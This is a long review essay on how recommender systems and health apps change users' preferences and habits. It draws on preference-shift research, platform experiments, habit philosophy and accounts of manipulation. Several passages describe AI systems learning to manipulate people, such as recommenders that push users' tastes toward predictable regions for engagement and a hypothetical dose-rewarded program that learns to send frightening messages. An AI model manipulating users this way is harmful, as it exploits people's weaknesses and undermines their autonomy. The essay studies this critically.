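In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tried to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences if a company released it. Their method trains a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences, simulates her next choice from the new recommender's list and adds that choice to her history. It repeats these steps to forecast how her preferences would develop.

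A designer cannot tell from a forecast alone which changes to avoid, so the researchers chose two reference points they considered fairly safe. These were the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if the recommender picked items at random. They then asked how much she would value her new choices if she still had the reference preferences. A large drop in value suggests that the change may be one to avoid.

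The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained on long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only one round ahead. But it scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences, against 1.99 for the other recommender. It had moved most users' tastes into one region of the possible range. When the researchers added both reference points to the long-term system's reward, its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21 and its engagement fell to 5.28. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might well consider large.

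The researchers deliberately gave the simulation regions of taste in which users chose less randomly, so it could hardly have produced a different kind of result. It shows that a long-term system can find and exploit such regions if they exist, but not whether real people have them.

The random recommender is also an odd stand-in for life without a recommender, since people who leave a feed don't start reading at random. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. A patient who learns to value a treatment she used to skip has moved away from her initial preferences, just like a user whose interests a feed has narrowed.

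### Whose preferences should count

A better penalty would have to separate good changes from bad ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine whether any general rule can do this. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. They replace it with a family of functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in, and let the system's actions move the person from one state to another. The total score becomes

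Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at time t, a_t is the system's action, and θ is the state of mind that does the judging. The designer has to decide which θ to use.

The paper's main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently scores this content at −100, but would score it at +100 once he became a conspiracy theorist. If each exposure gets the score Bob gives it at the time, the total is −100 after the first exposure, zero after the second, and positive from the third onwards. According to the paper, recommenders trained on long-term engagement implicitly use this rule, because they record each click when the user makes it.

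A theorem generalises the example to cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person gives a higher average reward per round after the change than she ever could before it, then changing her is the best policy over a long enough period. The initial loss affects only how long that period must be. In the example, 50 further rounds would make up for even a loss of 20 clicks.

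However, a shorter period does not always help. Clickbait attracts clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimises over one round will choose it, while one that optimises over more rounds may not. In the toy case, the loss comes first and the gain later. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and each has a serious fault.

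| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Does it permit unwanted influence? | Does it forbid useful influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, as with Bob | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes, and more freely, because earlier objections count for nothing | No |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Sometimes | Often, because it holds her to her first views |
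| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | Sometimes | Yes, if it would improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how her preferences develop | No | Yes, and doing nothing may be the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Yes, as with clickbait | Yes, if it takes more than one step |
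| Privileged reward | A standard that the designer considers correct | Sometimes | Depends on the standard |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of herself that she could become | No | Often, and doing nothing may be the only option left |

The initial-reward rule can leave a person badly off, even though it gives the system nothing to gain from changing the judge. In the paper's counterexample, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him in that life, however miserable he is.

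The researchers' own proposal, unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. A pill reminder would pass if the patient wanted it beforehand and would still be glad of it later. Bob's conspiracy feed fails because he objects to it now. But the test includes even strange states of mind. If the patient could come to believe that her medicine was poison, her objection in that state could rule out the reminder.

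We also can't use the mathematics to distinguish Bob's case from a good one. If a tutor gets a boy who hates reading to read novels, and the boy grows to love them, the scores could be exactly the same as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues accept that changing the story can turn an objectionable influence into a desirable one without changing any of the numbers, and they conclude that designers have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

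Part of the problem may come from assuming that a person has only one set of preferences at a time. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values, all of which can conflict at the same moment. Clicks are mostly evidence of short-term wants. If a user clicks on gossip every night and wishes she didn't, her clicks already conflict with her other preferences, even if those preferences never change.

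### Evidence from real platforms

All of these results come from simulations or invented examples. In their post, zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but doubts that existing ones do. Changing people's preferences is hard, so any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with random variation and with the gain from showing people what they already like. A commenter on the post suggests a simpler explanation, that feeds contain extreme content because people click on it. The feed then shows them more, which may make them more extreme, but the system never sacrifices immediate clicks to get more later.

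The two explanations lead to different predictions. In the toy case, a system that looks ahead gives up 0.2 clicks in the first round. If feeds only ever show whatever gets the most clicks now, the simpler explanation is enough. The same commenter suggests offering an algorithm a choice between a popular item and a less popular one that makes the people who click on it more polarised. A system of the kind Russell describes would sometimes choose the less popular item. The harm to the user may be the same either way, but the difference matters to the designer, because shortening the reward period can only remove an incentive that depends on later rounds.

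Russell admits in the World Economic Forum interview that nobody outside the companies knows the answer, because they can't access the records of what users saw and did. He says the claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people holds "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". There is evidence that companies have used suitable methods. Another commenter on zdgroff's post cites a paper in which Facebook experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, but adds that a system without long-term planning might have done as well.

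The best field evidence comes from a more recent paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, active American users of X were randomly assigned to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia gives the number of participants as 4,965. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. The paper reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

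An earlier study with Meta found that turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 election had no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University. One possible reason is that the algorithm had already influenced users. On X, the algorithm's effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found lasting changes in which accounts people followed. If a feed changes whom a user follows, switching off the algorithm will not undo that change. This makes it harder to treat an off switch as proof that users can easily leave.

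The X experiment is good evidence that content changes people, but it did not measure whether they became more predictable or whether the algorithm gained from the change. The Netflix experiment described earlier is weak evidence against narrowing, but it looked at viewing, not political opinion. As a more direct test, the post proposes giving one group a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see which is easier to predict.

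### When a score takes over

A system can also make people predictable without learning anything about them. In Nguyen's example of value capture, a couple skipped the opera because of devices that only counted their steps.

Suppose a woman walks for her health, for the view and to see a friend. On a given evening she might take the hill, the canal or the short path to her friend's house, and an observer would have to know a lot about her mood to guess which. If a score based on steps comes to dominate her reasoning, she takes the longest route, which anyone with a map can predict. Whoever designs the score can also redirect her by changing what it counts. For example, doubling the points for hills would lead her to take the hill.

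This differs from Russell's mechanism in where the change happens. In the toy case, the feed adjusts its content to the user's clicks, and she may never know what it is maximising. A captured walker knows her step count and has made it her own goal. Asking whether she is satisfied will not reveal the problem, because she now measures satisfaction in steps. Under the final-reward rule in the table, her case would count as a complete success.

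A score is most likely to mislead when people can easily raise it without improving what it measures. A medication app that displays a streak of logged doses rewards the patient for tapping "taken". If side effects make her skip a pill, she may tap it anyway to keep the streak. The app's records then look regular, and her doctor doesn't see the missed dose that would have prompted a change of drug.

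### Training people to give predictable feedback

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Inferring people's values from these judgements requires a preference model, which is a rule for how values determine judgements. If people don't follow the rule, the system infers the wrong values. Developers usually respond by looking for a better rule, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's judgements closer to the rule.

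Participants compared short paths in a driving game in which each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. One preference model adds up the points along each path. Another, based on regret, measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available. Suppose one path goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, scoring −1, while the other goes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. The first model predicts that people will prefer the path with the coins, and the regret model predicts that they will prefer the path towards the goal.

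The researchers measured success by cross-entropy, which is lower when a given model assigns higher probabilities to people's answers. The measure therefore reflects how predictable people had become to that one model.

In groups of about 40 people, showing each path's total or its regret moved answers significantly towards the matching model, even though nobody told people to use the figures. Teaching people to calculate the figures, in groups of ten, also worked for both models. When people trained on one game then judged paths in another, the training carried over for the adding-up rule but not for regret. The researchers suspect that regret was tiring to calculate, and the untrained group already answered much as the regret model predicted.

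Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers significantly towards the adding-up rule, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, one new wording moved answers significantly towards a model other than the intended one.

More predictable answers usually helped the software learn the right goal. But when people were trained to add up points, their answers closely followed that rule, and the software learned a worse goal from them than from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule's limited ability to identify the goal. Predictability is therefore a poor sole target, even for a system meant to learn what people want.

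The study defends this kind of influence on the grounds that it changes how people report their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game because the researchers had taught everyone the same points and the training took little time. Outside a game, there is no list of points to check people's reported values against. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research in which people formed their preferences partly in response to the question, for instance favouring a treatment described by its survival rate over the same treatment described by its death rate. If they are right, people who learn to answer in a certain way may also come to value things differently.

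### Choosing as if already predicted

People may also adjust their behaviour to a prediction that nobody has really made. Naito and Shirado, whose repeated two-box game was described earlier, ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the first two, each person chose once, without knowing what the AI had predicted. The contents of the uncertain box were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking that box alone.

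In the first study, with 200 people, 41% gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided. In the second, with 601 people, 42 to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI.

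Naito and Shirado estimate that people earned between 10.7% and 42.9% less on average than if everyone had taken both boxes. The range is wide because the loss depends on what the AI predicts. About 43% of people gave up a dollar, an average loss of about 43 cents per person. That is about a tenth of the $4 that taking both boxes pays if the uncertain box is always full, and over 40% of the $1 it pays if that box is always empty.

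Giving up the dollar can make sense for someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, provided she thinks the AI is accurate enough. If she thinks it is right with probability q, she expects 3q dollars from one box and 4 − 3q from both, so one box is better when q is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at only 62 to 63% on average, and people who took one box gave estimates similar to those who took both. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 from one box and $2.14 from both, so their stated beliefs do not seem to justify taking one box even by this reasoning, although individual estimates varied.

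The paper's title says that faith in AI can narrow the futures people consider, but their choices became less uniform. An observer who always guessed "both boxes" would have been right about 85% of the time with the random generator, but only 55 to 58% of the time with the AI. The supposed prediction made people's behaviour harder to forecast in these one-off choices, whereas in the repeated game it made the AI's fixed predictions more accurate.

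A company could gain from this even if its software predicted nothing. The third study gave 303 people three hypothetical situations. In one, a mobile phone company had already given a discount to customers it predicted would use little data, and was now offering everyone a free 5GB coupon. Declining the coupon could not affect the discount. In another, an employer had already made offers to candidates it predicted would not interview elsewhere, and participants chose whether to accept an interview with a rival. Across the three situations, people gave up the extra benefit in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when human experts had, so the effect does not depend on the predictor being a machine.

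## Whether a habit shaped by a machine can be a person's own

Suppose an app has trained a patient, over three months, to take her tablet after breakfast without thinking about it. Is the habit her own? She might have picked up the same habit from a nurse or from her mother. Whether the app used hidden or exploitative methods is a separate question, since she could come to value or hate the habit whether or not the methods were fair.

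### The argument from deliberation

Autonomy means governing one's own life, and many philosophers have connected it with thinking things through. A simple argument against apps that train habits goes like this:

- A person acts autonomously only if she deliberates about what to do.
- Habitual actions dispense with deliberation.
- Habitual actions are therefore not autonomous, and a system that instils habits makes people less autonomous.

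An early version of this worry appears in *Kant on Education (über Pädagogik)* (1803). Kant wanted moral education to rest on maxims, principles that a child can see for himself are reasonable, because these train the mind to think. Discipline, he argued, forms habits instead, and these weaken over the years. Philosophy Talk's *To Habituate or Not to Habituate* puts Kant's view more bluntly, saying that someone who does the right thing out of habit does it for the wrong reason. But this is a test of an action's moral worth, which is harder to meet than a test of whether the action is the person's own. The stricter test doesn't suit a patient who takes her tablet out of habit, since she isn't trying to earn moral credit.

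The conclusion also relies on the unstated premise that a person whose individual actions are less autonomous is less autonomous overall. Even if no habitual action were autonomous, someone with many habits might have more control over her life as a whole than someone with none.

### How automatic habits are

The features of automaticity described earlier need not occur together. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction: Habitual Action, Automaticity, and Control*, add that each comes in degrees. People who pick up a coffee cup out of habit adjust their grip and reach almost every time. They can also deliberately control a habit, as when someone signs an important document more slowly than usual. *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building* treats complete automaticity as a hypothetical extreme and suggests that complex habits in real life reduce the need for conscious thought but do not eliminate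 it.

Some philosophers argue that habit and deliberation are compatible. Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, sets out three requirements for a habit, and automaticity is not one of them. The person must be disposed to do something in certain circumstances, have done it often enough in those circumstances before, and have the disposition because of that repetition. The circumstances can include the person's own goal, so a man may decide to go home and then choose his route out of habit. Hornett, in *The Force of Habit*, also argues that people can act out of habit and from deliberation at once. A patient who wonders whether her tablet is safe with a new antibiotic, checks the leaflet and then takes it as usual seems to do both.

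So the claim that habitual actions involve no deliberation is too strong. But most pill-taking is not like the morning with the antibiotic. A habit saves effort largely because the patient doesn't deliberate every day, so a critic can weaken the premise to say that habitual actions usually begin without deliberation on the day. The argument then depends on whether an action must begin with deliberation that day to be autonomous.

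### Control without deliberation

Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, argues that a person can control what she does without deliberating about it. Pollard borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. If the driver is happy with its speed and direction, he may never touch the wheel or the brake, but he is still in charge because he is ready and able to intervene. Pollard calls the equivalent power over one's own behaviour "rational intervention control". A person has it if she can notice when there is good reason to intervene and then intervene appropriately.

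A person can intervene in a habit by adjusting it or abandoning it. Someone who walks to work by the same route every day adjusts the habit by taking an umbrella when it rains or stepping around a crowd. The same walker might abandon it for a day because floods have closed the office or because they want a change. Pollard classes a repeated behaviour as a compulsion if the person can do nothing about it. People tend to stop blaming a smoker who has tried patches, gum and hypnosis and still can't give up. But habit does not excuse a British driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and keeps to the left.

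An example from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza seems to count against this account. Sally is turning right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor lets her steer, but would have turned the car right himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally seems responsible for the turn even though she could not have prevented it, so responsibility may not depend on the power to intervene. Pollard replies that steering carefully already involves being ready to correct the car, and that the instructor deserves some of the credit for the turn. Outsiders who stand ready to override someone have the control, and she has less than she thought. By this reasoning, an app that would return its user to her routine whenever she tried to leave it would reduce her control even if she never tried.

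Being able to stop something does not make it one's own action, however. Bermúdez and Felletti describe a counterexample by the philosopher Asma, in which a woman regularly goes to physiotherapy and the therapist moves her arm up and down. She can stop the session whenever she likes, but the movement is still the therapist's action. Similarly, a patient who wears an automatic insulin pump and could switch it off consents to her treatment but has not acquired a habit of taking insulin.

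Pollard's account is weakest when people aren't paying attention. A person can intervene only if she notices a reason to, and people often pay less attention when they act out of habit. Bermúdez and Felletti give the example of someone who is late and resolves to hurry, but takes as long as always in the shower. *The Addict in Us all* says more generally that choosing the right goal is not enough to control behaviour. *Habit-formation strategies enhance long-term outcomes of a self-compassionate touch micropractice* makes the stronger claim that when habits and intentions conflict, people usually follow the habit. Gardner and colleagues think many of the studies behind such claims never tested a habit against a contrary intention.

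Control over a habit is a matter of degree. One patient would notice a changed dose on the label right away, while another would swallow the tablet first. An app may influence whether a user comes to notice such changes in time, for instance by showing the dose every morning instead of just a "done" button.

Pollard's argument is about responsibility, which is different from autonomy. A man can be responsible for biting his nails and still wish he didn't. But the argument removes the reason for requiring fresh deliberation before every autonomous act. If autonomy required that, hardly anyone would be autonomous while walking, driving or talking.

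### What habits make room for

Routines can add to a person's autonomy by freeing her to think about something else. James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), describes living creatures as bundles of habits, and Philosophy Talk quotes his advice to hand over the details of daily life to the "effortless custody" of habit. Some evidence supports this. *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* reports that students who deliberately built study habits with an app had fewer motivational conflicts as the habits became more automatic. According to *Creature of Habit*, habits also help people with cognitive decline, because acting on a habit takes less effort than pursuing a goal.

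The benefit depends on what the person does with the attention she saves. If a pill app spares a patient five minutes of worry and then fills them with videos, she may have gained little that she wanted. The argument therefore supports only habits that leave room for people's own projects.

People also form habits to constrain themselves. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about precommitment, in which a person binds her later self. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A woman who asks an app to help her run every morning is doing something similar, because she is guarding against the wet mornings when she may not want to go. Pollard holds that people are doubly responsible for what they do out of a habit they acquired on purpose, because they chose the habit and can still interrupt it.

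A habit differs in two ways from the rope that held Ulysses. The runner can stay in bed if she makes the effort, whereas Ulysses could not free himself. But her habit has no end date, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. Pollard compares deliberately acquiring a habit to programming oneself, and warns that it takes continued vigilance.

Help from software does not by itself make the runner's habit any less her own. Parents teach their children to wash their hands and say thank you, and few people think of these habits as alien. If outside help disqualified a habit, almost nobody would have any habits of their own. *Autonomy and Habit*, which draws on Hegel, treats freedom as a matter of degree and holds that determining oneself always involves some determination by others. But the runner's request does limit what the app may do on her behalf. She asked for a running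 habit, not a habit of weighing herself or checking a league table.

### Habits that stop adapting

Even a habit that someone chose and controls today may become harder to change. Delacroix (2022) raises this worry in *Habitual Ethics?*, a book that otherwise defends habits. The book describes a jogger who goes out at seven every day for weeks but still has to will herself out of the door. One morning the jogger finds herself on the pavement in running clothes, five minutes before a video call she had prepared for the night before. She has forgotten the call, but she can celebrate that she no longer needs to remind herself of her fitness goals in order to run.

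Delacroix thinks that such habits support good judgement as long as they stay plastic, or able to adapt when a person's surroundings or aspirations change. Data-driven systems can shape habits with unusual precision, and Delacroix fears that people who rely on these systems may lose the ability to revise the resulting habits.

One of the book's examples is a social media user whose friend has been burgled. Her feed starts to favour crime reports, shows her advertisements for burglar alarms when her activity suggests anxiety, and introduces her to people with similar fears. She buys an alarm. Three months later she learns that a watchdog has found the advertisements overly manipulative and that she can get a refund, but she keeps the alarm and is glad she bought it. By then she has joined the neighbourhood watch, is campaigning for random identity checks, and ignores both left-leaning news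 and invitations from old acquaintances.

Her approval is hard to interpret. The philosopher John Christman, whom Delacroix quotes, accepts that people do not choose most of their traits. He tests a trait by whether the person would feel alienated from it if she reflected on how she came to have it. Delacroix finds this test appealing when the influence is narrow, because the person can judge the trait by the rest of her character. In the alarm case, the feed has also affected the woman's news, friends and politics, so it is hard to find a part of her outlook from which she could judge the habit independently. For Delacroix, the harm is losing the capacity to change, which can happen even to someone who is content.

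Ordinary life can narrow people too. If the same woman had moved to a village where everybody talked about burglaries, she might have become just as preoccupied. One difference is that a feed built to hold her attention shows her more about security each time she responds, while a village doesn't adjust to her. Nobody knows how often this leaves people unable to change. Delacroix acknowledges that research on social media and polarisation has produced mixed results. The experiments on X and Netflix described earlier did not measure whether people could still revise their habits when they wanted to.

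While circumstances stay the same, measuring how predictable someone is can't show whether a habit is their own. A patient who could change her medication routine and one who couldn't may have identical records for years, differing only after a doctor changes the time of the dose.

### One habit among many

A habit can also be harmful through its effect on a person's other habits. Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2023) argue in *Personal Autonomy and (Digital) Technology* that technologies affect autonomy by favouring some networks of habits and obstructing others. They use the enactive approach to the mind, which treats a habit as a self-sustaining pattern involving the brain, the body and the surroundings. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) illustrates this with a smoker who has a baby daughter and can no longer smoke freely at home. Without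 that support, the whole habit may break down.

In this approach, a person's identity is a network of habits that have to fit together. González de la Torre and colleagues give the example of someone who scrolls through TikTok whenever faced with a blank document. Each repetition strengthens the habit, which suits the platform but may crowd out the writing that matters more to the person. They count a habit as bad when it endangers the network as a whole, so this one could harm the user even if she enjoyed every video and could put the phone down at any moment. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* explains that such a habit can arise because habits regulate themselves both individually and as part of the network, and the two kinds of regulation can conflict.

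A well-integrated set of habits may still be a bad one. The woman with the burglar alarm has habits, friends and opinions that support one another. A heavy drinker whose friendships and weekends centre on the pub may also have a coherent life, and an app that helped him stop drinking would disrupt much of it. By a standard of preserving his existing network, the app would be harming him. The initial-reward rule in the table above has the same fault, because it holds people to their first views. It is more useful to ask what a new habit would displace and let the person decide whether the exchange is worth it.

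### Three cases

Two years after asking the app for help, the runner may no longer care about running but still find herself tying her shoes at seven. An established habit can outlast its goal, as *Creature of Habit* notes. *Habits, Identification and Forms of Life* instead holds that habits express a person's identification with a way of life and would stop if she identified with another. But as Douskos observes, people often reject a habit and still struggle to break it.

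The runner's old request explains why she runs, but it doesn't show that she still wants to. If she notices that she has lost interest and stops, nothing has gone badly wrong. If she tries everything to stop and fails, she has a compulsion by Pollard's standard. The habit may also work so smoothly that she never asks herself whether she still wants to run, and then her endorsement has lapsed without anyone noticing.

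She asked for help with the mornings when she feels reluctant, so the app should not treat every such morning as a change of mind. It could ask her at a calmer time, perhaps on a Sunday afternoon every three months, whether she still wants the habit. If she says no on two or more of these occasions, she has probably changed her mind, and the app should help her stop.

Suppose the software in an office building slows the lifts by a second or two each week. After a few months, a man who works there has formed a habit of taking the stairs without knowing it, and he is fitter for it. Whether the owners were entitled to do this depends on what one thinks of their method. The habit itself seems no worse than many he picked up in childhood without choosing them. If he hurts his knee, he will notice that he has a reason to take the lift instead.

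He has not endorsed the habit, though, because he has never thought of it as something to keep or drop. The owners can easily assume that he would approve if he knew, and he can't correct them while he remains unaware. If he finds out and decides he is glad, the habit becomes his own from then on. His approval would also be better evidence than that of the woman with the alarm, because the software changed only one small part of his life, and he can judge the result using friends, information and values that it never touched.

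The last case is a woman who has accepted 24 small routines from various apps, including a stretch, a language lesson and a breathing exercise. Each takes 15 minutes, and she endorsed each one after trying it. Together they take six hours a day. She is awake for 16 hours and works for eight, so she has two hours left for meals, friends and anything unplanned, and she would have refused this schedule if someone had shown it to her in advance.

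None of her decisions was foolish on its own. The first routine took 15 minutes out of eight free hours, but the last took 15 minutes out of two and a quarter. She judged each routine on its merits, and no designer was responsible for the total. The routines pass Pollard's test because she can skip any of them. Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran's approach works better here because it includes how habits affect one another. González de la Torre and colleagues warn that platforms divide people into separately managed pieces of behaviour. This has happened to her even though every app helped her with something she wanted. To fix the problem, she needs a way to review the whole day. A single list of all her routines, or a week with every app switched off, might be enough.

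### What makes a habit one's own

A habit shaped by a machine can be a person's own if three conditions hold. The person must endorse it over time, meaning she still approves of it when she calmly considers it alongside the rest of her day. She must be able to notice a good reason to stop and to act on it without the system prompting her to resume. She must also be able to revise the habit as her circumstances and values change. She does not have to deliberate each time, have thought of the habit herself, or have known about it at the start.

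A habit can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. The runner who has lost interest may be able to stop or revise her habit, but she no longer endorses it. A smoker may approve of smoking and have switched brands several times, yet be unable to stop when his doctor tells him to. The woman with the burglar alarm approves of her new routines and could skip the neighbourhood watch on any night, but she has cut herself off from many of the people and much of the news that might lead her to reconsider.

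## Telling support from manipulation

A man who takes the stairs because a building's owners slowed the lifts may be glad of the habit and still object to what they did. He might object to their method, because they never told him, or to their motive, if he learned that they only wanted to save electricity. People make both complaints about apps, and both are complaints of manipulation, which is roughly influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or bypasses her judgement. Accounts of manipulation differ in detail, and therefore in which apps they cover.

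### The same tools for help and for profit

The philosopher Sax argues in *Optimization of What?* (2021) that the conditions for empowering the users of a health app largely overlap with the conditions for manipulating them. Suppose a woman keeps giving up on meditation and wants an app to help. The app needs data about when she gives up and a way to target her, such as offering a shorter session on the evenings she usually skips. It also needs her trust, since she has to hand over the data and take the suggestions seriously. A company with all three could also find the evening when she feels worst and offer her a yearly subscription then.

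Commercial health apps earn money from purchase prices, advertising, extra features, subscriptions or users' data. In every case, according to Sax, more active users mean more potential income. Providers therefore design their apps to maximise engagement (how often and how long people use them) and, through it, conversion (turning users into profitable ones). Any improvement in health is then a by-product. This argument seems least convincing for an app that charges once, since its maker earns little from repeat visits. It is more convincing for subscriptions, because the company loses a customer if the woman learns to meditate without the app, even though her health has benefited.

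Companies keep their methods secret, so Sax looked at job advertisements. In October 2018 Headspace, a meditation app with tens of millions of users, advertised for an analyst to identify "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". Sax accepts that the advertisement suggests, but does not prove, that the company runs the app to maximise engagement. Almost any business with subscribers might advertise such a job, so the advertisement is better evidence of the company's incentives than of how it treats people. What users see is easier to check. The blog of MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter, took up around 80% of the app's home screen, and some posts were advertisements presented as health advice. One post, about a day in the life of a yoga teacher, promoted skincare products.

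### Four features of manipulation

Sax places manipulation between rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which makes every alternative too unattractive to choose. Using someone is not enough. A bandit who stops a train by tying a person to the tracks uses that person as a pawn but doesn't manipulate them, because the plan doesn't depend on steering what the victim decides. Influence on a person's decisions is manipulative, in this account, if it has four features:

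- The manipulator intends it.
- It serves the manipulator's ends, and the manipulator either ignores the person's interests or serves them only as a means to those ends.
- It targets something about the person that the manipulator knows, infers or presumes to be exploitable, such as a fear or a bias.
- The manipulator never announces it.

Most selling has the first two features, which is why Sax requires all four. Sax admits that even a billboard could arguably qualify, since a company puts it up on purpose, to make money, by playing on a common desire, and without announcing any of this. But Sax argues that not every case deserves the same scrutiny. A billboard shows everyone the same message in one place, while the company behind an app can learn about each user over months and contact her at any moment.

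Sax largely follows Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation but rejects their claim that manipulation is hidden by definition. They argue that a person who knows someone is trying to influence her can weigh that fact like any other, and the decision is still partly hers. Sax's counterexample is someone who used to work in Headspace's data science department and knows exactly how the company chooses when to prompt users. She could explain which of her insecurities the app is using to sell her a subscription, and still buy it. For Sax, the main wrong is building a system that searches for people's sensitive points in order to exploit them, whether or not those people realise it.

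The two accounts also disagree about hidden influence that is well meant. If the owners slowed the lifts purely for people's health, Susser and colleagues would presumably call it manipulation. Sax would not, because Sax's account excludes influence that comes from real concern for the person, as when a parent gets a child to stay at home and do her homework. Sax considers this a strength, but with apps it looks more like a gap, since a company or a health service can sincerely believe it knows what is good for people. Sax's account handles the complaint about motive better than the complaint about method.

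Intention is also harder to identify when a program learns its own methods. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues described earlier, programs learned to act for later gains that nobody had put in their reward. Sax looks for the intention in the design of the app as a whole, not in each message. On this view, a company that rewards a program for engagement and lets it find the means has arguably intended whatever works. But suppose a health service rewarded a program only for doses taken, and the program learned to send anxious patients frightening messages because those worked best. It would be hard to identify a manipulator, even though the messages would be as frightening as if someone had chosen them.

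### The vague line

A reminder to log lunch may help one MyFitnessPal user stick to their goals and worsen another's eating disorder. Sax therefore calls the line between helpful and manipulative design vague, and doesn't think anyone can draw it by looking at the technology alone. A potentially helpful app becomes potentially manipulative when its provider pursues engagement "systematically and indiscriminately", that is, with every user, whether or not more use is good for them.

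*Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (Sax, 2021), a dissertation on the same apps, recommends judging the relationship that develops as a user keeps returning, rather than each interaction on its own. An observer can learn very little from one reminder, but over a year might see that the app stopped sending them when a user was doing well, or sent them most often when she was about to cancel.

Sax also suggests that health apps should have something like a duty of care. A company that collects large amounts of data about its users would have a responsibility not to target their health-related weaknesses for profit, and it could use the same data to decide whom to leave alone. But a company can't spare users with eating disorders unless it can identify them, so the duty might require it to hold even more sensitive data.

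### Users who are easier to harm

People who are ill, old or dependent on others may benefit most from persuasive technology and be least able to protect themselves from it. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, allows designers to use non-rational means, such as defaults, emotions and peer pressure, on three conditions. The technology must not significantly block or burden the user's other options. The user must know that it is there to influence her, and by what means. She must also share its goal.

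Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who lives independently and forgets her medicines. She uses a GlowCap, a pill-bottle cap that flashes when a dose is due. If she agrees, the company also sends reports on her doses to her family and carers. She may feel unable to refuse because she relies on her family and carers, and they might use the reports to decide that she belongs in a nursing home. The device helps with her forgetfulness but may leave her feeling more powerless.

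Elisa is in her early twenties and has exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off calories. She uses MyFitnessPal, whose badges and comparisons with other users can worsen an eating disorder. But she wants to lose weight, may know what the badges are for, and could delete the app, so she seems to meet all three conditions. Jacobs avoids this result by also requiring that the influence serve the person's best interests, but then someone other than Elisa has to judge what those are.

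To make sure that users really agree, Jacobs proposes asking for separate consent to the goal, the techniques, the kind of messages and the use of data. An app for drinking less might ask a user to approve a limit of two units a week, a daily record of her drinks, up to five texts a day and the storage of her data. For each, she could answer yes or no or ask for more information, and she could change her answers later. Being able to change them is especially important because the app is meant to change the person who gave the consent. Four short questions are easier to read than pages of terms, although someone with ten such apps may soon tap "yes" without reading.

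The option to quit isn't enough protection, because a user who objects to a system can't always stop using it easily. Jacobs gives two examples. In one, a person recovering from burnout uses an app as part of a return-to-work programme, and leaving the app would complicate her return. In the other, an employer has provided the technology and the employee would have to repay its cost if she stopped.

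### Nudging

A nudge arranges people's options so that they are more likely to choose what the designer thinks is best for them, without taking any option away. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, call this libertarian paternalism. According to *Digital Wellness and Persuasive Technologies* (Specker Sullivan and Reiner, 2019), a major part of Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudges is that someone has to arrange the options anyway. A cash machine must return the card either before or after the money, and people are less likely to leave the card behind if it comes first. Nudges are also meant to lead people to what they would choose if they had all the information and no biases.

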